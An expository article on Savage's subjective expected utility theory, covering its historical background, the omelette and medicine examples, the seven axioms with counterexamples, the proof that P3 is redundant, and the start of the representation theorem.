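# Savage's subjective expected utility theory and why it recommends its own use

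## States, consequences and acts: the materials of Savage's theory

Subjective expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when one does not know what each option will lead to. The American statistician Leonard Savage published his version in 1954, and it remains the best known among economists and philosophers. It starts from a person's preferences among uncertain options. Savage proved that if those preferences obey seven axioms, the person chooses as if they had given a probability to every way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to everything that might happen to them, and then taken an option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theory is "subjective" because the probabilities are that person's own. Someone else with the same evidence may have different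 ones without either person being unreasonable.

### Two half-theories before 1954

Savage came to the problem from statistics. The leading statisticians of his day took a probability to be a frequency. On their view, a coin has probability one half of landing heads because about half of a long run of tosses land heads. A claim about a single case then has either no probability or a probability of 0 if it is false and 1 if it is true. A statistician who holds this view cannot express the support for a hypothesis as a probability, or calculate which action has the best expected result. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972), Savage called this a real inadequacy and preferred a "personalistic" view, on which a probability measures one person's confidence in a proposition. *From Wald to Savage*, by Giocoli, begins slightly earlier, with Abraham Wald's behaviourist approach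 to statistics.

A personalistic view of probability needs a way to measure a person's confidence. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working independently in the 1920s, used bets. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the idea with a game. John names a price for a bet that pays 100 dollars if a certain politician wins re-election. Patrick then decides which of them buys the bet at that price and which sells it. Suppose John's confidence in the re-election is 0.25. If he names 40 dollars, Patrick can make him buy, and John pays 40 for a bet he values at 25. If he names 10, Patrick can make him sell that bet for 10. Only a price of 25 protects him either way, so his price reveals his probability. Ramsey and de Finetti also proved that a person's prices for a group of such bets are safe from a "Dutch book", a combination of bets that loses money whatever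 happens, exactly when the prices obey the laws of probability. Someone who names 60 dollars for a bet on rain and another 60 for a bet on no rain breaks those laws, and can end up paying 120 for a certain 100.

The game works only if John values money in proportion to its amount, which is roughly true of small stakes and false of large ones. Daniel Bernoulli made that point in 1738, against the old advice to take whichever gamble has the highest expected winnings. A pauper whose lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing can reasonably sell it for 9,000. A prudent merchant insures a ship even though he knows that the insurer profits on average. Bernoulli concluded that such people maximise the expected "moral worth" of their wealth, which grows more slowly than the wealth itself. Savage admired the idea but found the argument mystical, because Bernoulli neither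 defined moral worth nor gave a reason to maximise its expectation.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, supplied both in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates their way of measuring utility with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility depends on what chance of Cardiff, in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, would make the traveller indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and carry the same information, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

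This procedure presupposes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states when a person can be understood that way. Take a finite set of outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and all the lotteries that yield them with stated probabilities, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The theorem uses four conditions on a person's preferences among these lotteries. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that B is at least as good as A exactly when, for any C and any probability $p$ above zero, a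 $p$ chance of B with C otherwise is at least as good as a $p$ chance of A with C otherwise. The preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the person ranks every lottery by the sum $p_1u(o_1) + \dots + p_nu(o_n)$, where $p_i$ is the lottery's probability of yielding $o_i$. Any other function that represents the preferences in this way has the form $au + b$, with $a$ greater than zero.

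By 1954, one theory derived probabilities by taking the value of money for granted, and another derived utilities by taking probabilities for granted. Neither is enough for a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit in doubtful weather, because she isn't given the odds and her life is not a sum of money. Savage set out to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey had proposed axioms in 1926 that would yield nearly the same result, though without a full proof. Ramsey's essays had had little influence, but Savage thought them close in spirit to the opening chapters of his own book.

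### States, events, consequences and acts

In Savage's theory, the *world* is whatever the person is uncertain about, and it can be as small as one egg. A *state* is a description of that world, "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and exactly one state is actual. An *event* is a set of states. If the world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, there are 4,096 states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 states, and the event that at least one is rotten contains 4,095.

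A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person and matters to them, such as money, health, the approval of friends, or the well-being of other people. Savage suggests thinking of consequences as states of the person rather than states of the world. This division separates belief from desire, because the person has beliefs about states of the world and cares about consequences.

An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act. In Savage's example, a cook is making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. The cook must either use the sixth egg or waste it, and has three acts to choose from.

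| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The table contains two states and six different consequences, so there are 36 ways to assign one of those consequences to each state. Savage's theory requires preferences among all 36, though only three are available in the example. Six of the 36 are *constant acts*, which give the same consequence in every state. One of them, which nobody could perform, yields a six-egg omelette with no saucer to wash even if the sixth egg is rotten. The theory still includes constant acts so that sure outcomes can be ranked along with everything else, but critics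 have asked whether a person can have preferences about such acts at all.

The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, and so might not know what the first act leads to. Savage's answer is to add columns to the table. Combining the condition of the egg with the answer to the culinary question gives four states, and in each of them every act has a definite consequence. He treats decisions that lead to further decisions in the same way. If the omelette fails, somebody has to find another breakfast, so "break it into the bowl" is several acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that ends badly, have toast". A whole plan, however many steps it has, counts as a single act chosen now. Savage called this the "Look before you leap" principle and admitted that it is preposterous if carried to extremes, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. In practice people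 apply it to problems they have simplified to a manageable size, and he could give no general rule for simplifying them.

### Preference

The last of Savage's basic notions is *preference*, a relation between acts. Loosely, a person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ if they would take $f$ when only those two were available. Savage distrusted introspective reports of preference and wanted it to be observable in choice. Indifference is hard to observe this way, because someone who is indifferent between two acts will still take one of them. Savage's test is to add a tiny bonus to one act in every state. If the person was indifferent, the bonus should settle the choice. He conceded that the test is partly circular, since whoever applies it must already know what counts as a small bonus.

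It is hard to learn a person's full ranking of options by observing his choices. A hot man would like a swim best, a shower next and a glass of beer least. Offered all three, he takes the swim, which doesn't reveal how he ranks the other two. Asking him afterwards to choose between a shower and a beer does not help, because he would now be comparing a swim and a shower with a swim and a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, after which the experimenter draws two at random and gives him whichever he ranked higher. For most purposes, though, Savage was content to ask people what they would do in a described situation.

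Savage defines preferences among consequences in terms of preferences among acts. A person prefers one consequence to another if they prefer the constant act that always gives the first to the constant act that always gives the second.

### Expected utility

With these materials the rule itself is short. Write $p(s)$ for the person's *credence* in state $s$, meaning their degree of belief in it, measured as a probability. (Savage's own term is "personal probability".) Write $u(f(s))$ for the utility of the consequence that act $f$ gives in that state. When there are finitely many states, the expected utility of the act is

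$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Pettigrew (2023) works through a medical case in *On choosing how to choose*. A patient has one of two illnesses, with credence 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2, and the patient's present condition has a utility of 3. Medicine 1 almost cures Illness 1 (utility 9) but does nothing for Illness 2 (utility 3). Medicine 2 makes a patient with Illness 1 worse (utility 0) but completely cures Illness 2 (utility 10).

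| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The patient should take Medicine 2. The margin is narrow, since Medicine 1 would have the higher expected utility if the credence in Illness 1 rose above 7/16, or about 0.44. Changing the scale of the utilities does not affect the choice. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives totals of 11.8 and 13, in the same order as before. But the rule needs more than a ranking of consequences, because the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. If the utility of Medicine 1 against Illness 2 were 5 instead of 3, the ranking of the four results would not change, but Medicine 1 would score 6.6 and become the better choice.

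The calculation uses the same two credences for both medicines. That is legitimate here because taking a medicine neither changes which illness the patient already has nor provides evidence about which it is. Savage's theory relies on this assumption, called *act-state independence*, throughout.

The patient's two medicines form a *decision problem*, a set of available acts from which the chooser must take one. A *decision theory* is a rule that determines which acts in a decision problem are permissible, given the chooser's credences and utilities and, in some theories, an attitude to risk. It may permit several acts, as expected utility theory does when acts tie for the highest score. Other rules can give different results for the same table. Wald's maximin rule, for example, ignores the credences and picks the act whose worst result is best. The worst result is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for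 Medicine 2, so maximin requires Medicine 1.

### How people should choose and how they do

Savage's axioms can be read as a description of how people choose or as a standard for how they ought to choose. Savage called these the empirical and normative interpretations and compared both with logic. As psychology, logic predicts that people who believe certain premises also believe what follows from them. This prediction is useful but often false, since a person who always satisfied it could recite the digits of pi. Logic is mainly useful for checking one's own beliefs, and Savage wanted his axioms chiefly for a similar purpose, "to police my own decisions for consistency". On the normative interpretation, evidence that people violate the axioms does not refute the theory, just as common fallacies do not refute logic.

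Savage did not claim that he could compel anyone to accept his axioms. To a person who knowingly broke them and preferred to follow their own taste, he could only reply that when he found himself in such a conflict, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did on finding a contradiction among his beliefs, and wanted to revise something. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that this reply does not protect the normative theory from the evidence, because the case for the axioms relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. The objection has some force against Savage's own way of arguing. If an axiom has authority because people, on reflection, wish to obey it, then it matters whether they do wish to, and we can only find that out empirically.

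One question is whether a reasonable person must accept all seven axioms, and how much accepting them implies about that person's beliefs and values. Another, which does not depend on finding the axioms attractive, is whether expected utility theory recommends its own use. Since a plan counts as an act, a person can use a decision theory to choose among plans for making decisions, and can check whether the theory recommends the plans that follow its own advice. Pettigrew's *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) proposed this as a test of decision theories, and *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, applies it to Savage's theory and several of its rivals.

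## The seven axioms and the work each one does

Savage called his axioms postulates and numbered them P1 to P7. Each restricts a person's preferences among acts. Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are acts, $x$ and $y$ are consequences, and $x$ also stands for the constant act that always gives $x$. The statement $f \succsim g$ means that the person finds $f$ at least as good as $g$, $f \succ g$ that they prefer $f$, and $f \sim g$ that they are indifferent. The act $f_E h$ gives whatever $f$ gives if event $E$ happens and whatever $h$ gives if it does not.

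### P1: a complete and transitive ranking

P1 applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions of completeness and transitivity to acts. For all acts $f$, $g$ and $h$, either $f \succsim g$ or $g \succsim f$ (or both). If $f \succsim g$ and $g \succsim h$, then $f \succsim h$.

A diner who prefers fish to pasta and pasta to soup obeys P1 if he also prefers fish to soup, and violates it if he prefers soup to fish. When Savage caught himself in a cycle like this, he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences. Transitivity also covers indifference, where it is easier to violate. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, describe a person who wants only to avoid one bad result, and who ignores any difference of three quarters or less in its probability. Suppose three acts lead to the bad result with probabilities 1, 1/2 and 0. The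 person is indifferent between the first and the second and between the second and the third, but prefers the third to the first.

P1 is necessary for scoring acts with numbers, because real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. It also guarantees that any finite set of available acts contains one that the person likes at least as much as any other.

The main objection to completeness is that being undecided is different from being indifferent. Someone offered one job as a lawyer and another as a musician may be unable to rank them. Savage's own test for indifference is to add a small bonus to one option. If she were indifferent, an extra 100 dollars a year for the law job should make her prefer it, and often it doesn't. Counting her indecision as indifference would violate transitivity, because she would be indifferent between music and law, and between music and law with the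 bonus, while preferring law with the bonus to law without it.

Savage knew that people feel this kind of indecision. He considered replacing P1 with a partial ordering, which would let some pairs of acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would make the theory much less powerful and hardly more realistic. He added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question, and later theorists who allow for indefinite beliefs have carried one out. Pawitan and Lee think completeness is unlikely to trouble statisticians, although people often have no explicit preference between acts they have barely thought about. None of this shows that the undecided job-seeker is unreasonable. She will have to take one of the jobs, but taking it does not prove that she ranked it at least as high as the other. Savage kept completeness because it makes the theory stronger and simpler.

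### P2: ignoring the states where two acts agree

P2 concerns pairs of acts that give the same results outside some event. For all acts $f, g, h, h'$ and every event $E$,

$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f_E h' \succsim g_E h'.$$

The results that two acts share do not affect which act is better. Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with four bets on a three-horse race.

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
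|---|---|---|---|
| On A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On A and C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On B and C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Let $E$ be the event that A or B wins. Outside $E$, the top two bets agree because both pay nothing if C wins, and the bottom two agree because both pay 100 dollars. Within $E$, the third bet pays the same as the first, and the fourth pays the same as the second. So a person who prefers the bet on A to the bet on B must also prefer the bet on A and C to the bet on B and C.

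The table also shows why Savage needed P2 to define *conditional preference*, which is preference between two acts given that some event happens. He wanted to define this without referring to what the person would learn, so he altered the two acts to agree outside the event and considered which altered act the person prefers. But there are many ways to make the acts agree. In the table, we can fill the last column with zeros or with hundreds. Suppose that someone prefers A to B when the column contains zeros, but prefers B and C to A and C when it contains hundreds. Then there are two conflicting answers to whether they prefer betting on A or on B, given that C loses. P2 rules this out by requiring the same preference however we fill the column. We can therefore say that $f \succsim g$ *given* $E$ when $f_E h \succsim g_E h$ for some act $h$, because any other $h$ would give the same result.

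A taste for predictability can lead someone to violate the sure-thing principle. Harju and colleagues imagine a person who values three prizes at 0, 2 and 5, and who scores an act by its expected value plus the probability of its most likely prize. Before a fair coin is tossed, this person chooses between the middle prize and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the top prize and otherwise the bottom one. They receive what they chose if the coin lands heads, and a fixed prize if it lands tails. When the fixed prize is the bottom one, the gamble scores 1.8 and the middle prize scores 1.5. When the fixed prize is the middle one, the gamble scores 2.5, but the middle prize is now certain and scores 3. Changing a prize that both options share has reversed the preference. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised the best-known choices in which real people's preferences reverse in this way.

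### The businessman and the sure-thing principle

Many writers call P2 the "sure-thing principle", but Savage used that name for a looser idea, which he introduced with a story. A businessman is considering buying a piece of property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he decides to buy, without knowing who will win. Savage thought that no other principle of decision, except perhaps P1, would find such ready acceptance. He did not make it an axiom because it refers to what a person knows, and using it would have required further axioms about knowledge.

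The story does not look much like P2 because, as Pawitan and Lee point out, P2 involves four acts and the businessman considers only two. The connection becomes clear when we add a third act, buying only if the Democrat wins. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) uses an act of this kind in a short proof. "Buy" and "buy only if the Democrat wins" differ only if the Republican wins. The businessman prefers buying given a Republican win, so he prefers "buy" to "buy only if the Democrat wins". "Buy only if the Democrat wins" and "don't buy" differ only if the Democrat wins. He also prefers buying given that event, so he prefers the conditional purchase to "don't buy". By transitivity, he prefers "buy" to "don't buy". The seller might never agree to a conditional purchase, but under Savage's theory the businessman must still rank it. The argument also relies on act-state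 independence, since it would fail if buying the property could affect the election.

This derivation treats "if he knew the Republican would win" as a conditional preference. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that it has another reading. On the first reading, the businessman knows the winner but the results of his acts still depend on other uncertain matters, such as interest rates. By the principle, he should then prefer one act to another if he prefers it given each event in a finite partition (a list of events of which exactly one must happen). On the second reading, the winner settles everything that matters, so each act has one definite consequence for each winner, and he should compare those consequences directly. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, given P1, the first version of the principle is equivalent to P2 and the second to P3.

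Some ordinary reasoning uses both P2 and P3. Baccelli and Hartmann add an Independent candidate to Savage's story. If the Republican wins, buying has a better consequence than not buying. If the Democrat wins, the consequence is worse, and if the Independent wins, it is better, but given that one of those two wins, the businessman prefers on balance to buy. He should therefore buy. He compares two definite consequences if the Republican wins and two uncertain acts if either of the others wins, and neither P2 nor P3 justifies his conclusion by itself. Calling P2 alone the sure-thing principle leaves out P3, which Savage also had in mind.

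### P3: consequences keep their ranking

P3 uses the concept of a *null event*, one that the person treats as virtually impossible. Event $E$ is null if $f_E h \sim g_E h$ for all acts $f$, $g$ and $h$, so the person does not care what they would get if $E$ occurred. Someone certain that only horses A, B and C are running would not pay a cent to change what a bet yields if a fourth horse wins. Every subset of a null event is null, and so is any finite union of null events.

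P3 states that if $E$ is not null, then for all consequences $x$ and $y$ and every act $h$,

$$x \succsim y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_E h \succsim y_E h.$$

A person who prefers 100 dollars to 50 must also prefer the larger prize when it is paid only if horse A wins. The event can neither reverse the preference nor reduce it to indifference.

Savage discusses an apparent counterexample to P3. A person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the bathing suit. If they knew the picnic would be far from water, they would prefer the racket. Savage replies that consequences, in his sense, are experiences rather than possessions. Examples are a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. The location of the picnic does not change how the person ranks these experiences. This reply protects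 P3, but a sufficiently fine description of the consequences can explain away almost any violation, so the axiom rules out little until someone fixes how finely to describe them. Critics also argue that the value of a consequence can depend on the state, however carefully one describes the consequence.

P3 connects the ranking of consequences to the ranking of acts. Given P1 and P2, it is equivalent to a dominance rule. If $f$ has a consequence at least as good as that of $g$ on every event in a finite partition, then $f \succsim g$, and if its consequence is also strictly better on some non-null event, then $f \succ g$. Abraham Wald's school of statisticians used a similar rule to discard inferior procedures. Savage said it appealed to them partly because people who rank consequences alike must then agree about some acts, even if they disagree about probabilities.

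### P4 and P5: finding out what a person thinks more probable

Savage wanted to infer from a person's choices which of two events they think more probable. Suppose a man has two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that he has no other stake in their condition. If he names the brown egg, he presumably thinks it more likely to be good.

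This test works only if his choice of egg does not depend on the size of the prize, and P4 guarantees that. For all events $A$ and $B$, and all consequences with $x \succ y$ and $x' \succ y'$,

$$x_A y \succsim x_B y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x'_A y' \succsim x'_B y'.$$

The man violates P4 if he names the brown egg for a dollar and the white egg for a penny. Savage admitted that people might do this, because a penny is not worth careful thought. He chose to pretend that thinking takes no time or effort, because he suspected that treating deliberation as another act to decide on would lead to an endless regress.

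A violation can also arise without carelessness. Harju and colleagues describe a person who thinks odd-numbered and even-numbered states equally probable. This person values a bottom prize at 0 and a top prize at 3 in every state, but values a middle prize at 1 in odd states and 2 in even ones. If a winning bet yields the top prize and a losing bet yields the bottom one, they are indifferent between betting on odd and betting on even. If a winning bet yields the middle prize instead, they prefer to bet on even, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.5 for odd. An observer who saw only the second choice would wrongly infer that they thought an even state more probable. P3 does not exclude this case, because the person ranks the three prizes in the same order in every state.

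P5 requires at least one pair of consequences with $x \succ y$. A person indifferent to everything that could happen would violate it. Every event would be null for that person, and none of their choices would be evidence of their beliefs. Savage thought such a case too trivial to study.

The first five axioms let us define "at least as probable as". For a given person, event $A$ is at least as probable as $B$ if $x_A y \succsim x_B y$ whenever $x \succ y$. This relation has three properties we would expect of probability, and Mayo-Wilson shows which axioms each property depends on.

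- The relation ranks all events, completely and transitively. P1 supplies most of this. P5 is needed so that there is a prize to test with, and P4 so that the result for one prize holds for every other.
- Adding the same event to two others does not change their order, provided it overlaps neither. This follows from P2. In the table of horses, adding C to a bet on A and to a bet on B means that both also pay if C wins, and the shared payment cannot affect the choice.
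- No event is less probable than an impossible one, and a certain event is more probable than an impossible one. P3 gives the first part, because it implies that staking a prize on an event is never worse than having no chance of the prize. P5 gives the second.

### P6: events small enough to ignore

A ranking of events does not yet contain numbers. To get them, Savage assumed that a person can divide the world into events as improbable as they like. P6 states that if $f \succ g$ and $x$ is any consequence, then there is a finite partition $A_1, \dots, A_n$ of the set of states such that, for every $i$,

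$$x_{A_i} f \succ g \quad \text{and} \quad f \succ x_{A_i} g.$$

However good or bad $x$ may be, replacing the results of either act with $x$ on a small enough event will not change the person's preference. Tossing a coin is one way to get small events. Ten tosses divide the world into 1,024 events, one for each sequence of heads and tails, and more tosses divide it more finely. Savage notes that the coin need not be fair, as long as every sequence is improbable enough.

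Someone who would never accept any additional chance of death, however small, for a lesser good violates P6. Savage doubted that such people exist, remarking that death cannot have infinitely negative utility for anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend. A person who is certain which state is actual, and judges acts only by their results in that state, violates P6 for a different reason. Any finite partition has one event that contains that state, and changing an act's result on that event can always change the person's preference.

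P6 excludes every finite set of states, including the two in the omelette table. It also makes each individual state null. If a state were not null, any event containing it would be at least as probable as that state, and no partition could divide the world finely enough. The forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* points out an odd consequence, that one act can be better than another in every state although both have the same expected utility. Suppose the states are the positive integers, each with probability zero. (This is possible because Savage's probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events.) An act that yields a utility of $1/n$ in state $n$ is better in every state than one that always yields 0. But its utility exceeds any given positive number in only finitely many states, so its expected utility is also 0. The dominance rule equivalent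 to P3 does not apply, because it compares acts over finitely many events, not infinitely many states.

### P7: acts with infinitely many consequences

P1 to P6 are enough to prove that a person maximises expected utility when choosing among acts with finitely many possible consequences. P7 extends the result to all acts. It states that, for any event $B$, if $f \succsim g(s)$ given $B$ for every state $s$ in $B$, then $f \succsim g$ given $B$, where $g(s)$ is the constant act that always gives what $g$ gives in state $s$. It states the same with every $\succsim$ reversed. So if a person finds $f$ at least as good as each consequence $g$ might yield, they must find $f$ at least as good as $g$ itself.

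Savage constructed a preference that satisfies P1 to P6 but violates P7, and Harju and colleagues adapted it. Let the states and the consequences both be the positive integers, and let each integer have probability zero while the odd numbers together have probability 1/2. To score an act, the person takes the limit, as $m$ grows, of the probability that its consequence is at least $m$, then subtracts the probability that its consequence is 1. Every constant act scores 0 or less. An act $g$ that gives $n$ in each state $n$ scores 1. An act $f$ that gives $n$ in each odd state $n$ and 2 in every even state scores 1/2. The person therefore prefers $f$ to every consequence that $g$ could yield, but prefers $g$ to $f$. This could not happen with finitely many consequences, because the limit would then be zero for every act.

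### Why P3 is redundant

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other axioms. Textbooks and lecturers had presented the seven axioms as if each were needed for more than sixty years. Hartmann's paper misstated P5 and P6. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected the wording and pointed out that the proof uses neither, so the result depends only on P1, P2, P4 and P7.

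No event can reverse a preference between consequences. Suppose $x \succsim y$, and let $x_E y$ be the act that gives $x$ on some event $E$ and $y$ elsewhere. Both of its consequences are at least as good as $y$, so $x_E y \succsim y$ by P7. The acts $x_E y$ and $y$ differ only on $E$, so $x \succsim y$ given $E$.

We still have to show that only a null event can reduce a preference to indifference. Suppose that $x \succ y$ but that the person is indifferent between them given $E$. Then staking the prize $x$ on $E$ is no better than staking it on an impossible event. By P4, the same holds for every other prize, so given $E$ the person is indifferent among all consequences. Applying P7 within $E$ then shows that they are indifferent among all acts given $E$. So $E$ is null by definition, and P3 does not apply to null events.

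The proof needs P7, even though P3 has nothing to do with infinity. Baccelli and Hartmann stress that P3 is not redundant in the version of Savage's theorem that omits P7 and covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Suppose a person scores an act by a weighted sum of its utilities, with a total weight of 2 on the states where a coin lands heads and −1 on the states where it lands tails, each spread evenly over a fine subdivision of those states. This person prefers a sure 100 dollars to nothing and satisfies P1, P2, P4, P5 and P6. But they would rather have nothing than a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the coin lands tails, as though tails were less probable than an impossible event. This preference violates P3 directly, and it also violates P7 because the ticket cannot yield anything worse than nothing.

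Peter Fishburn's full version of Savage's proof, published in 1970, uses a weaker P7 that applies only when the person strictly prefers $f$ to everything $g$ might yield, or everything $g$ might yield to $f$. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proves that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6. P3 is therefore redundant on Fishburn's version as well, but showing it this way also requires P6.

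P3 is the only redundant axiom. Harju and colleagues found, for each of the other six, a preference that violates that axiom and satisfies all the rest, including P3. They suggest that nobody noticed the redundancy earlier because researchers assumed someone had already checked, and because most courses teach the version with finitely many consequences, where P3 is needed. Removing P3 from the list does not help its critics, because anyone who thinks the ranking of consequences may reasonably vary with the state must now also reject P1, P2, P4 or P7.

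### Demands of reason and structural assumptions

Savage offered P1 to P4 as standards of consistency. P5 to P7 are better understood as structural assumptions that the proof needs. P5 ensures that the agent prefers some consequence to another, P6 ensures that the states can be divided into sufficiently small events, and P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences.

P6 is the clearest case, because a person can maximise expected utility and still violate it. Suppose someone considers only the six results of a fair die and values money in proportion to its amount. She prefers a sure dollar to nothing. If we replace the dollar with a loss of 100 dollars on one face, the act has an expected loss of almost 16 dollars, so she prefers nothing. She cannot divide the world more finely than one face, so she violates P6, although there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. She could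 satisfy P6 by also considering tosses of Savage's coin, which would give her more states, but she can be consistent without considering them.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, draw the line slightly differently, describing P1 to P5 as intuitive conditions that every expected utility maximiser satisfies and P6 as a technical one. They also show that two weaker assumptions can replace P6 when acts have finitely many consequences. The first is that there is no infinite sequence of equally probable, non-null events that do not overlap. The second is that if improving an act's result from $y$ to $x$ on some event turns it from worse than $g$ to better than $g$, then there is some part of that event where making the improvement leaves the person exactly indifferent between the new act and $g$. A world of equally probable states, such as the faces of the die, meets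 both conditions if there are only two prizes.

The line is blurred in other places. Savage defended P7 as in the spirit of the sure-thing principle, and it is hard to see how a reasonable person could prefer $f$ to everything $g$ might yield and still choose $g$. Completeness is part of P1, which is counted among the demands of reason, but Savage defended it on the grounds that the theory would lose power without it. A person with incomplete preferences may violate none of the other axioms.

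## From preferences to probability and utility: the representation theorem

Savage's main result is a *representation theorem*. It shows that there are numbers whose order matches a relation, in this case a person's preferences among acts. The proof first derives probabilities from preferences among simple bets, then uses them to measure utilities. Ramsey had worked in the opposite order, as Fishburn explains in *Subjective Expected Utility*. He used an event that a person treats as an even chance to measure utilities, then derived all other probabilities from those utilities. For example, if someone is indifferent between a sure consequence $d$ and an act that gives a better consequence $c$ if $A$ happens and a worse one $e$ if it does not, the probability of $A$ is $(u(d)-u(e))/(u(c)-u(e))$.

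Ramsey's method needs consequences that differ in value by arbitrarily small amounts, while Savage's needs events of arbitrarily small probability but can work with only two consequences. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth sees Ramsey's requirement as a weakness, because someone who sorted all consequences into good and bad could surely still have degrees of belief.

### Ranking events by preferred bets

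P1 to P5 let us rank events by which one a person would rather have a prize depend on. Adding a third event to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the order if it overlaps neither. Savage called a ranking with the properties these axioms guarantee a *qualitative probability*, and many later writers call it a *comparative probability*.

These properties already support some arithmetic. Suppose $A_1$ is at least as probable as $B_1$, and $A_2$ at least as probable as $B_2$. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ do not overlap, and neither do $B_1$ and $B_2$, then "$A_1$ or $A_2$" is at least as probable as "$B_1$ or $B_2$". The proof is short when $A_2$ and $B_1$ do not overlap either. Adding $A_2$ to the first pair shows that "$A_1$ or $A_2$" is at least as probable as "$B_1$ or $A_2$". Adding $B_1$ to the second pair shows that "$B_1$ or $A_2$" is at least as probable as "$B_1$ or $B_2$", and the result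 follows by transitivity. It also follows that two events are equally probable if we can cut them into the same number of pieces and match the pieces in equally probable pairs. The proof of the representation theorem eventually derives numerical probabilities by counting such pieces.

This stage uses very few of the preferences that Savage's axioms cover. Neth keeps P4 and P5, requires completeness and transitivity only among bets with the same two prizes, and replaces P2 and P3 with two weaker conditions. The first is that a bet is never better than getting its better prize for certain, or worse than getting its worse prize for certain. The second is that the preference between two bets does not change if both also pay on the same further event. Neth proves that a person satisfies these conditions exactly when their ranking of events is a comparative probability. Someone who cannot rank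 two careers, or who violates P2 when choosing among complicated gambles, may therefore still rank events consistently by probability.

### A ranking that fits no probability

De Finetti conjectured that every comparative probability on a finite set of states matches some numerical probability. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959 with an example that has five states. An example of the same kind uses a race between five horses. Give horses A, B, C, D and E the weights 2, 6, 10, 13 and 22, and suppose that a bettor ranks sets of horses by their total weight. Four of his comparisons are:

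- D is more probable than A or C (13 against 12).
- B or C is more probable than A or D (16 against 15).
- A or E is more probable than C or D (24 against 23).
- B or E is more probable than A, C or D (28 against 25).

We can now reverse the last comparison and change nothing else. No other set of horses weighs between 25 and 28, so the reversal does not disturb the rest of the ranking. It also doesn't violate the rule about adding events. The two sets share no horses and together include every horse, so there is nothing to remove from both or add to both. The new ranking is still a comparative probability.

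But no numerical probability matches the bettor's ranking. If one did, the probabilities of the four events he now considers more probable would add up to more than those of the four he considers less probable. Yet A, C and D each appear twice on both sides, and B and E once on both sides, so the totals are equal. The ranking can also cost him money. Suppose he holds a one-dollar ticket on each of the four less probable events. He would pay a small fee to exchange each ticket for one on the corresponding more probable event. After four exchanges, his tickets pay exactly what the original ones did, whichever horse wins.

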